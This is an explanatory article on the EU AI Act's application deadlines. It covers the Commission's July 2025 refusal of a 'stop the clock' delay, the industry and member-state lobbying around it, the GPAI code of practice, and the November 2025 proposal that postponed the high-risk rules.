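# "No stop the clock, no grace period, no pause": the European Commission's July 2025 statement on the AI Act and the delay that followed

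## The AI Act's deadlines and the campaign to postpone them, to July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told a press conference that for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act "there is no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". Foo (2025) reported the remarks for Reuters in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. It also places separate duties on the providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of tasks and power chatbots. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but each part has its own application date, from which companies must obey it. Regnier was answering a campaign to postpone those dates. The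 GPAI date did not change, but in November 2025 the Commission itself proposed postponing the high-risk dates, and a new law did so in July 2026.

### The timetable and who can change it

Two law-firm briefings from the summer of 2025 give the timetable that legislators had set for the AI Act: Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025).

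| Application date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; the duty to ensure AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for GPAI models; penalties, except those for GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Obligations for Annex III high-risk systems (stand-alone uses such as hiring or credit scoring); transparency obligations |
| 2 August 2027 | Obligations for Annex I high-risk systems (AI in regulated products such as medical devices) |

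Companies were counting on two aids to compliance. Both were late, and nearly every request for a delay started from the lack of one or the other. The first was harmonised standards, technical specifications from the European standards bodies. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025), they were delayed by several months or more, from August 2025 until well into 2026. The second was the code of practice, a voluntary document that GPAI providers can sign to help show compliance, which had missed its deadline of 2 May 2025.

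The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. One of its departments, the AI Office, supervises GPAI models. The Commission cannot amend the AI Act on its own. The application dates are written into the regulation, so changing them requires another law, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) must both adopt. In *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Andrews quotes Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, as saying that any change would have to go back through the legislative process, and that substantial revisions would take longer than altering a word or two about dates.

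There was very little time left to postpone the GPAI rules, which were due to apply on 2 August. Inside Global Tech noted on 12 June that Parliament's last plenary session before the summer was in the week of 7 July. Parliament and Council would have had to finish negotiating before 10 July, and the Commission had not yet made a proposal.

"Stop the clock" is Brussels shorthand for a short amending law that postpones application dates without changing the obligations. The phrase came into the AI debate from sustainability policy. Earlier in 2025, as part of the Omnibus I simplification package, the EU had adopted a directive delaying parts of its rules on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence. According to Inside Global Tech, that directive went from proposal to publication in under seven weeks, one of the fastest EU legislative procedures ever.

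Under a grace period, the rule applies on the original date, but some companies need not comply yet, or the authorities cannot yet fine them. The Act already had a small one, since the penalties that began in August 2025 did not cover GPAI providers. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, cites a Euronews report that the Commission was considering offering another to companies that signed the code of practice. Fortune (2025) described a later version in a November 2025 draft, which would have given companies already deploying high-risk systems one year before enforcement.

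A general moratorium would go further than either and suspend the whole Act, including the prohibitions that had applied since February. Press coverage blurred the terms. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* described calls for a moratorium, although the letter it covered concerned obligations that had not yet begun.

### From the first press reports to the ministers' meeting

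On 26 May 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering a delay. According to *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application* (Bertuzzi, 2025), officials might stop the clock and use the time to pass amendments simplifying parts of the Act. The reasons were the dispute over the code of practice, pushback from industry and the late standards.

European technology companies were split over a delay. In Sifted's *EU could pause AI Act rollout amid industry backlash* (2025), Peter Sarlin, chief executive of the Finnish company Silo AI, said a delay of about six months would help firms implement the rules properly. Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of France Digitale, which lobbies for French start-ups and investors, called the idea "completely contemptuous of businesses", which had spent over a year adapting to the new law. Zenner had some sympathy for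 adding a year, but thought reopening debate on the Act itself would be "really toxic" for smaller companies.

Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, then brought the matter before the EU's ministers. Its ten-page note of 2 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), summarises complaints about digital regulation. One row of a long table suggests reusing the Omnibus I mechanism for technology laws, including the AI Act, where compliance tools such as standards are not available. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) presented this as a Polish proposal, but the note is more cautious, attributing the ideas to stakeholders and offering them "for further analysis". Apart from the Commission, the participants it names at the presidency's April roundtable were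 all industry associations.

The telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg on Friday 6 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025* (2025) page. Some reports, including Andrews's, say 5 June. The Council's *Media advisory* (2025) shows that the meeting ran over two days, with transport ministers on the Thursday, which probably explains the confusion.

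Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reports that Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, promoted the stop-the-clock idea in public session. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, asked for two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Germany's Karsten Wildberger was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López, objected, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." He supported simplification but did not want it to turn into deregulation.

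Henna Virkkunen, the Commission Executive Vice-President in charge of technology policy, gave the campaign its first official encouragement. She told the ministers that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if the standards and guidelines were late. She also complained that talk of delay had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Later that month, when MEPs asked about a temporary halt, she replied that the Commission was "currently implementing the AI Act", according to Reuters' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. Regnier was less definite in mid-June than on 4 July. Gülen (2025), summarising a Politico article in *Why the EU's landmark AI Act might not go as planned*, reports that the spokesperson affirmed the Act's goals but said that "all options remain open for consideration".

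Standerski explained Poland's position in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He said any delay to the GPAI or high-risk rules should depend on whether the compliance tools existed. He conceded that the timing was a problem, since the GPAI rules would apply in August and the Commission planned its proposal for the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules. Such an arrangement would leave the deadlines and providers' legal obligations unchanged.

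According to the same article, MLex understood that the Commission's internal discussions had so far concerned only the high-risk requirements. Poland and much of industry were also asking for a pause on the GPAI rules, which by that account the Commission was not discussing internally.

### The industry letters

CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. On 5 June, it complained that the August deadline left too little time. On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, it called for a "bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention" for as long as the necessary standards remained unavailable or delayed. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) does not specify a number of years. It puts the GPAI rules first because they were five weeks away and still lacked essential guidance.

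Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reports that just before that summit, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to come into force without common standards, and asked the EU to pause it. His stand prompted Johannes Schildt, founder of the Stockholm health company Kry, to draft his own letter. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published it on 30 June with the support of nearly 30 industry figures, including Anton Osika of the software company Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia and the investor Harry Stebbings. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, said that large firms could afford lawyers and compliance staff and would probably be fine, while start-ups might move elsewhere or lose investors. Synthesia's head of corporate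 affairs, Alexandru Voica, feared that without a common baseline each member state would interpret the rules in its own way.

Some of Europe's largest companies joined the campaign on 3 July, the day before Regnier spoke, with an open letter headed "Stop the Clock". It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies that the venture capital firm General Catalyst had assembled for the Paris AI summit in February. The letter, which is still on the initiative's website, was addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President Stéphane Séjourné and Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis.

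Reports differ on how many people signed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), following the Financial Times, reports the chief executives of 44 companies. heise online counted 46 companies, forums and associations, Quinn counted 49 business leaders, and Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) gives 50. The counts differ mostly because of what they include and when they were made. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* has 50 names, of which 46 are companies, three are associations and one is the initiative itself. The initiative kept adding signatures, and its site now shows 58. The early list included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies, as well as two developers of AI models,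 Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect, covering both the GPAI obligations due in August 2025 and the high-risk obligations due from August 2026. The initiative's own account, as reported by Silicon Canals, also included the high-risk rules due in August 2027. The request came 30 days before the GPAI deadline, which left less time than the nearly seven weeks needed for the sustainability directive, one of the fastest EU laws ever passed.

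The signatories argued that companies could not reasonably implement rules while guidelines and standards were still in preparation and the code of practice was unpublished. They said the two years would also allow "further simplification of the new rules". They described the legal environment as unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and as a threat to Europe's ability to compete. They hoped the law would be made lighter as well as delayed, but did not dispute the need for regulation. *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (Sifted, 2025) quotes Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company that signed, as saying his firm was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". Weber's first complaint was that a company deploying someone else's AI system takes on the duties of a provider if it makes a "substantial modification", and nobody could say what that meant.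 He also objected to 27 national interpretations of one law, and worried that European firms would suffer if American developers withdrew their models from the EU.

American companies had a more immediate interest in the GPAI rules because most of the models were theirs. Representatives of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and OpenAI met a member of Virkkunen's staff in early June. According to PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025), they wanted a simple code of practice that did not go beyond the Act, and "sufficient time" to implement it after publication. The US government had sent the Commission its own criticisms of the draft code that spring. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the Polish initiative on the day of the ministers' meeting, but much of their argument was against the law's content. They argued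 that its definitions were vague, that the burden fell hardest on American developers, and that small firms could face €300,000 to €400,000 in initial compliance costs for high-risk systems. A postponement would delay those costs without reducing them.

Some of the coverage left out these differences. Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML had all urged the Commission to delay the Act "by years". That fits the letter that Mistral and ASML signed. But CCIA Europe, speaking for Alphabet and Meta, had asked for a pause tied to the missing documents, which could have been shorter or longer than two years. Among governments, only Czechia had named a two-year term. Poland wanted conditions, Germany would accept an extension, Sweden wanted common standards first, and Spain opposed stopping the clock.

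### The case against a delay

Some of the sharpest doubts about a delay came from people in Parliament who accepted that the deadlines were tight. Zenner told Andrews that Voss's office and others had warned during the original negotiations that regulators and companies would not have enough time. He still thought the EU should implement the Act as well as it could, and that the worst outcome would be for the EU to look as if a little opposition could make it "give up all of our values, all of our plans". Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who co-chairs Parliament's monitoring of the Act, was readier to accept a pause but worried about its length. He said a long delay "deprives (the regulation) of the momentum it needs to work" (Duball, 2025, *Potential EU AI Act pause opens new questions*). The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak answered the industry's economic argument by saying that few European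 companies were using AI properly and that enforcing the Act would give more of them the confidence to adopt it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, saw the campaign as a push for less regulation overall. IAPP quoted its researcher Bram Vranken, who blamed the Commission's "misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation" for putting fundamental rights at risk in favour of large technology companies. The suspicion fits the US Chamber's paper better than it fits Standerski, who wanted any delay tied to finished standards and warned against an unconditional one.

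On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis. The organisations included Amnesty International, the European consumer federation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed both a stop-the-clock and any amendment of the Act. The signatories treated the two as connected and cited Omnibus I as an example. They wrote that it had "significantly diluted" the EU's corporate sustainability laws and that the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it. A promise of "targeted changes" to the AI Act therefore did not reassure them.

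The signatories also disputed that companies were the victims of late standards, arguing that industry actors were "mainly responsible for delaying this process" and were now citing the delay as grounds for a pause. They offered little direct evidence for this beyond a reference to Corporate Europe Observatory's work on standard-setting. But companies did have some incentive to delay. Bertuzzi had noted in June that a postponement might let them slow their own work on the standards, and Standerski was aware of the objection that a law with a conditional start date might never start.

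Five days after Regnier ruled out a pause, the signatories asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any proposal. They also asked the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say. They were concerned that the simplification package the Commission still planned for the end of the year could reopen the Act, whatever happened on 2 August.

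## What Thomas Regnier said on 4 July 2025

Regnier spoke at the Commission's regular midday briefing, in an exchange of just under eight minutes that was mostly about the AI Act. The European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) includes the video and a transcript. The transcript, evidently produced by software, has "MTA" for Meta and "Ven" for Virkkunen, so its odder words need checking against Foo's report for Reuters.

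### The question and the answer

A Bloomberg News reporter asked whether the Commission had any update on its timetable for the AI Act, given the calls "for stopping the clock, so to speak" from businesses and a few member countries. The reporter also asked when the Commission would say yes or no.

Regnier replied that he had seen a lot of reporting and letters, and that he would be as clear as possible. "There is no stop the clock," he said. "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He explained that the co-legislators (Parliament and the Council) had adopted the deadlines in a legal text, which the Commission was obliged to enforce. He said the prohibitions had started in February, the GPAI obligations would start in August, and the obligations for "high risk models" would follow in August 2026. He did not mention August 2027, when the rules for AI in regulated products were due to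 apply.

Regnier's statement covered more than the GPAI deadline, which was four weeks away. He listed August 2026 as a legal deadline alongside August 2025, and his wording did not make either date firmer than the other.

His reason did not fully support his denials, however. It explains why the dates bound everyone, including the Commission, unless the law was amended, but not why the Commission would decline to propose an amendment. The companies had asked for one, and the Commission had proposed one for the sustainability rules earlier that year. Regnier said there was "very little we can do" about the legal deadlines. That was true of the Commission acting alone, but only the Commission could start the process of changing them.

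### What he left open

In the same answer, Regnier said that the Commission took the concerns of industry and member states seriously and could do a lot "beyond the existing legal text". His first example was the code of practice. He said the Commission would present it in the coming days and "we can discuss when this will be implemented". The transcript then becomes garbled, and a phrase about the end of the year runs into one about administrative burdens. *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (Mukherjee, 2025) clarifies the phrase about the end of the year. A Commission spokesperson had told Reuters that the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, was discussing the timing of the code, "with the end of 2025 being considered".

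The Bloomberg reporter asked what implementing a voluntary code meant in practice. Regnier answered that providers would first sign it, and that the date by which they wanted to commit to its contents was open to discussion. Even a provider with until December to carry out the code's measures would still have had to meet its legal obligations under the Act from 2 August.

He also mentioned a service desk to help companies comply. In the transcript he speaks of it as already established, but IAPP, citing a LinkedIn post in which he expanded on his remarks, reported that the Commission was still setting it up.

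The third opening was the "simplification omnibus" due later that year, which Regnier mentioned in connection with administrative burdens. An omnibus is a package of amendments to existing laws, so it could change the legal text he had just cited as the reason for keeping the deadlines. He did not say whether it would affect the AI Act's dates, and nobody at the briefing asked.

### The questions about Virkkunen's interview

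Another reporter then raised an interview that Virkkunen had given to Politico earlier that week. According to the reporter, Virkkunen had said that the standards would be ready the next month, that the Commission would decide that same month whether to stop the clock, depending on the state of the standards, and that companies should have one year to comply once the standards were final. Two other accounts from those days support the reporter's account of when the Commission would decide. Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that Virkkunen had promised a decision by late August, "turning rumors into real prospects". Pinsent Masons, citing Politico, gave the same deadline and specified that the decision concerned the high-risk rules.

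The reporter told Regnier that the first point was wrong, because the standards would not be final until the summer of 2026. The reporter had good grounds, since the delay was public knowledge by April, when *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission might offer companies "alternative solutions" in the meantime. The correction also changes what the third point implies. If the standards arrived in the summer of 2026 and companies then had a year, the high-risk rules could not bind them until the summer of 2027, about a year after the date Regnier had just called a legal deadline.

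Regnier said he would "of course confirm" Virkkunen's remarks, in the sense that she was in touch with industry and would make sure the Commission addressed its concerns. He added that the Commission did not write the standards and that "they will be ready when they will be ready". The reporter asked again whether a decision would come the next month. Regnier replied that if Virkkunen said "they will be ready next month, we'll take it from there". His reply seems to refer to the standards, and it did not answer the question about the decision.

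These replies are hard to reconcile with a flat refusal. If the Commission was going to decide in August whether to postpone the high-risk rules, "no stop the clock" could only describe its position on 4 July. But a spokesperson is unlikely to correct an Executive Vice-President in front of the press, so Regnier's evasiveness is only weak evidence that he knew of a plan to postpone.

### The versions in circulation

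Reuters quoted Regnier as saying that "the provisions" had kicked in in February. The machine transcript has "the prohibitions", which is probably right. Prighter's *Entry into force and application* reproduces Article 113, the Act's timetable, as it stood that summer. Only the first two chapters applied from February 2025, and the second contains the bans. The slip matters a little because "the provisions" suggests that the whole Act was already in operation. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that "the general rules" had been in effect since February.

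Jackson (2025), in *EU Rejects Apple, Meta, Google, and European Companies' Request*, quotes Regnier as saying "there is no stopping the clock" and credits Reuters. Foo's report and the transcript both have "no stop the clock". In ordinary English, "there is no stopping the clock" means that nobody can stop it. Regnier was using "stop the clock" as the Brussels name for a kind of law, and said that there was no such law.

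Regnier's phrase "high risk models" caused more confusion. The Act's high-risk category covers AI systems, while its separate rules for models add extra duties for the most advanced ones, those posing "systemic risk". Jackson's article mixes the two up, describing model evaluations and adversarial testing as duties for general-purpose systems "classified as high-risk". Regnier meant high-risk systems, because he gave the date as August 2026 and only their rules were due to start then. The duties for systemic-risk models were due in August 2025 with the rest of the GPAI rules. A reader who took "high risk models" to mean the most powerful chatbots would wrongly conclude that he had spoken only about GPAI.

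What outlets left out of the briefing changed the story more than any of these variants did. Foo's short report contains the denials and the dates but none of the remarks that left room for change. The Decoder put two of the three denials in its headline and did not mention the timing of the code, though it noted plans to ease reporting for smaller companies. Jackson's headline announced a rejection, but the article mentioned the simplification plans and the possible delay to the code. IAPP mentioned the code and the service desk. The most careful headline was that of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry*, which ruled out only a "generalised" grace period, and only "at this stage". Those two qualifications fit the whole briefing better than the bare quotation does.

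Lawyers passed the stronger reading on to their clients. King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (22 July 2025) stated that the Commission had "ruled out any postponement" of the Act's application deadlines. Advising clients to prepare for the existing dates was sensible, since they were the law. But Regnier had not ruled out a later proposal, and Virkkunen had just announced a decision on one.

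### "No grace period" and the law as it stood

King & Spalding also wrote that the GPAI requirements would start "with no grace period or pause", and a few lines later that they would become enforceable after one year for new models and after two years for existing ones. The first statement leaves out this delay before enforcement.

Under Article 113, the chapter on GPAI models applied from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which allows fines on GPAI providers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* notes. Article 101 and the Commission's other enforcement powers applied from the Act's default date of 2 August 2026. Those other powers include requesting information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring measures against risks and having a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions'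 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission therefore could not compel providers to perform their duties for the first year.

Article 111(3) gives providers more time for older models (the text is reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have to comply by 2 August 2027. A model counts as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service or a finished product.

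A company that released one model in the EU on 15 July 2025 and another on 15 September would have faced different deadlines. The September model would have needed its technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content on the day of release, although the Commission could not fine the company for falling short until 2 August 2026. The July model was already on the market when the rules began, so the company would have had until 2 August 2027 to put the same things in place.

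These are grace periods in the ordinary sense of the term, so Regnier's second denial was inaccurate if he meant that the law had none. He probably didn't, because the question was about new delays. Mukherjee also reports that a Commission spokesperson had repeated the day before that the GPAI rules would apply on 2 August and that the powers to enforce them would start a year later. "No grace period" makes sense as a refusal to add anything to what the Act already allowed.

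### The code and the start of the GPAI rules

The Commission published the code on 10 July, six days after the briefing. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

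Meta refused to sign the code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also cited the European companies that had asked for more time. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach".

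On 1 August the Commission announced 26 signatories to the AI code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Google signed with reservations. Kroet (2025), in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, quotes Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, as worrying that the Act and the code "risk slowing down" AI in Europe. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list. Mistral had signed the "Stop the Clock" letter only four weeks earlier. Black Forest Labs, the other model developer that signed the letter, also appears on the Commission's list of signatories.

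The GPAI obligations began to apply on Saturday 2 August, as Regnier had said they would, and they bound Meta as well as the signatories. dpa's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) noted that individuals could already sue providers under the new law, although the AI Office would not start supervising them until later.

The code did not get the later start date that Regnier had said was open to discussion, but signatories got some leniency. In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission promised that, in the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission wrote that the office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Its separate guidance on signing used weaker wording, saying that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to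 have broken their commitments. Companies that did not sign had to explain how they complied by other means, and could expect more requests for information.

The Commission could not fine any GPAI provider before 2 August 2026, so Meta had the same protection from fines as Google. Signatories gained an assurance about how the AI Office would judge their first year, but their legal duties stayed the same. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, reporting on an analysis by two lawyers at the firm William Fry, overstated the benefit of signing when it described this arrangement as a "protected grace period" lasting until that date. The AI Office spent the year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models, and its enforcement powers began on schedule in August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand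 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

Virkkunen had promised an August decision on the high-risk rules. On 6 August, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that it would come no earlier than September, leaving companies in "regulatory limbo" over the summer.

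## How the Commission came to propose a delay, July to November 2025

August passed without the decision on the high-risk rules that Virkkunen had promised. That month, Bertuzzi observed that the wait was giving opponents of the rules a chance to lobby for changes. The Commission did not announce its decision until 19 November.

### Draghi, Volman and the wait for a decision

On 16 September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, spoke in Brussels a year after presenting a report on Europe's competitiveness. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty". But he said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that the codes of practice and the Commission's August guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He asked for a pause only in the next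 stage, which covered high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health. "In my view," he said, "implementation of this stage should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks."

Draghi set a much vaguer condition than companies had, giving no length for the pause and not mentioning standards. Companies had asked for a delay of two years or until the standards were ready, and anyone could check whether either point had been reached. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*, wrote that the speech added weight to talks on a delay that were already under way.

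Six days later Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told Parliament's civil liberties committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." He added that it was "not on the table". Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported this as a refusal to consider a stop-the-clock. But Volman had ruled out only a pause of the whole Act, which neither Draghi nor the signatories of the "Stop the Clock" letter had asked for. Euronews also described Draghi's request as a pause of the Act in general, which made Volman seem to be rejecting it.

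The Commission's next chance to announce a decision was 8 October, when it was due to publish a strategy on the use of AI across the economy. The day before, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause*, reported that it had still not decided and would now do so in time for its digital package in November. The standards were still falling behind schedule, and the extra month gave member states another chance to comment.

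### The leaked draft

On 7 November the Financial Times reported that the Commission was planning to pause parts of the Act. A Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that "various options" for delaying "targeted parts" of it were under consideration. Answering questions about the report at that day's briefing, Regnier said that a "reflection" was going on and the Commission had taken no decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). He also said that the digital omnibus "would be the appropriate framework" for addressing some of the concerns of industry and member states. In July he had mentioned the omnibus only in connection with administrative burdens.

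Reports disagreed about who would benefit from a one-year grace period in the leaked draft. The Financial Times story, republished by The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), first said it would cover companies breaching the rules on the highest-risk uses, then quoted a passage from the draft about generative AI systems already on the market. PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025) said it would cover "the most advanced AI models", and Fortune said it would cover companies already deploying high-risk systems.

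*LEAKED* (2025), a summary of the leaked text by the law firm CMS, describes a one-year grace period for providers of generative AI already on the market to add machine-readable watermarks to their systems' output. Fines for breaking the watermarking rule would have started only on 2 August 2027. A second summary, Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, notes that this freeze on fines would have covered newer systems as well. The watermarking rule, Article 50(2), is one of the Act's transparency obligations, so the grace period did not apply to the high-risk rules or to the duties of GPAI providers.

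The leaked draft contained no new dates for the high-risk rules. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) appeared under the headline "No 'stop-the-clock' for the AI Act". A Swiss summary of the leaked texts, datenrecht.ch's *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts*, mentions only a "possible adjustment" of the deadlines to allow for delays with standards and authorities. The Commission had apparently left open whether to postpone the rules.

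By 18 November journalists had seen a draft that moved the August 2026 date to December 2027. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) reported the draft from a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, where France and Germany publicly backed the postponement. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, said the Act came with "too many uncertainties" that were slowing innovation. In June Wildberger had been open to longer deadlines because the standards were late. He now argued more broadly that Europe should build products first and then examine how they worked.

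### The proposal of 19 November

The Commission's proposal, COM(2025) 836, tied the start of the high-risk rules to a decision by the Commission itself. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) reproduces the clause, under which the rules would apply after a decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available" (Chapter III covers high-risk systems). These measures could be harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. If no decision came in time, the rules would start on a fixed final date.

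| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original application date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Wait after the Commission's confirmation | 6 months | 12 months |
| Latest application date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Example: confirmation on 15 January 2027 | 15 July 2027 | 15 January 2028 |

In the example, the standards arrive at the end of 2026 and the Commission confirms in mid-January 2027 that companies have what they need. The provider of a hiring tool then has to comply from 15 July 2027, eleven and a half months later than under the original Act. For a medical device containing high-risk AI, the delay is five and a half months. If the confirmation came on 1 September 2027 instead, it would affect neither product's deadline, because both waiting periods would end after the final dates. The European Commission called 2 June 2027 an "important milestone"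 in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states on 15 December. After that day, a confirmation could no longer bring the Annex III date forward.

The Commission's public announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), made the link with standards sound firmer than it was. In it, the Commission told companies that they would have to apply the high-risk rules only "once the necessary support tools and standards are in place". But under the proposal, the rules would have started on the final dates even if the standards were still missing. The Commission told member states that it would publish guidelines to fill any gap.

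The delay could have given some products a lasting exemption. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Slaughter and May notes that the proposal moved this cut-off along with the application dates. Under the original timetable, a company launching a CV-screening tool in January 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. If the rules began to apply in December 2027 instead, the same tool could have stayed on sale without complying unless its design changed significantly.

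The delay would also have affected rules outside Chapter III. The Commission told member states that no AI system would count as high-risk until the chapter's first section applied. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, would therefore have had no practical effect until then.

The Commission dropped the general freeze on fines and left the other transparency obligations unchanged, but it kept a shorter grace period for watermarking. Providers of generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would have had until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as artificial. The Commission argued that adding technical marks to existing systems takes longer, particularly as companies were still waiting for a code of practice on marking. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* gave May or June 2026 as the code's publication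 date.

The proposal did not change the start date of the GPAI obligations, which had applied since August. It would have given the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model.

### Late standards and missing authorities

In the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission blamed delays by member states in designating the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess products, and delays in the standards, guidance and other tools that companies needed for the high-risk requirements.

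The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. They were due by August 2025. In July, the reporter who questioned Regnier expected them in the summer of 2026, around the time the rules were due to apply. In October, according to Morrison Foerster, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That was two to five months after the rules were due to apply, which gave the Commission a factual reason to change its position between July and November.

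Member states were also late in designating their authorities, which the Act had required them to do by 2 August 2025. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an undated joint letter from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, smaller technology companies said that eight of the 27 member states had designated market surveillance authorities and that 15 of 45 standards had been published. They asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules until August 2027 at the earliest.

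Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act negotiations for Parliament, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the missing authorities mattered more than the missing standards, because standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without someone to enforce it. The Commission made the same point about standards to member states in December. The late standards made compliance harder and more expensive, but they did not make a postponement legally necessary. If Caroli is right about the authorities, the national governments asking for more time had, as a group, caused much of the problem.

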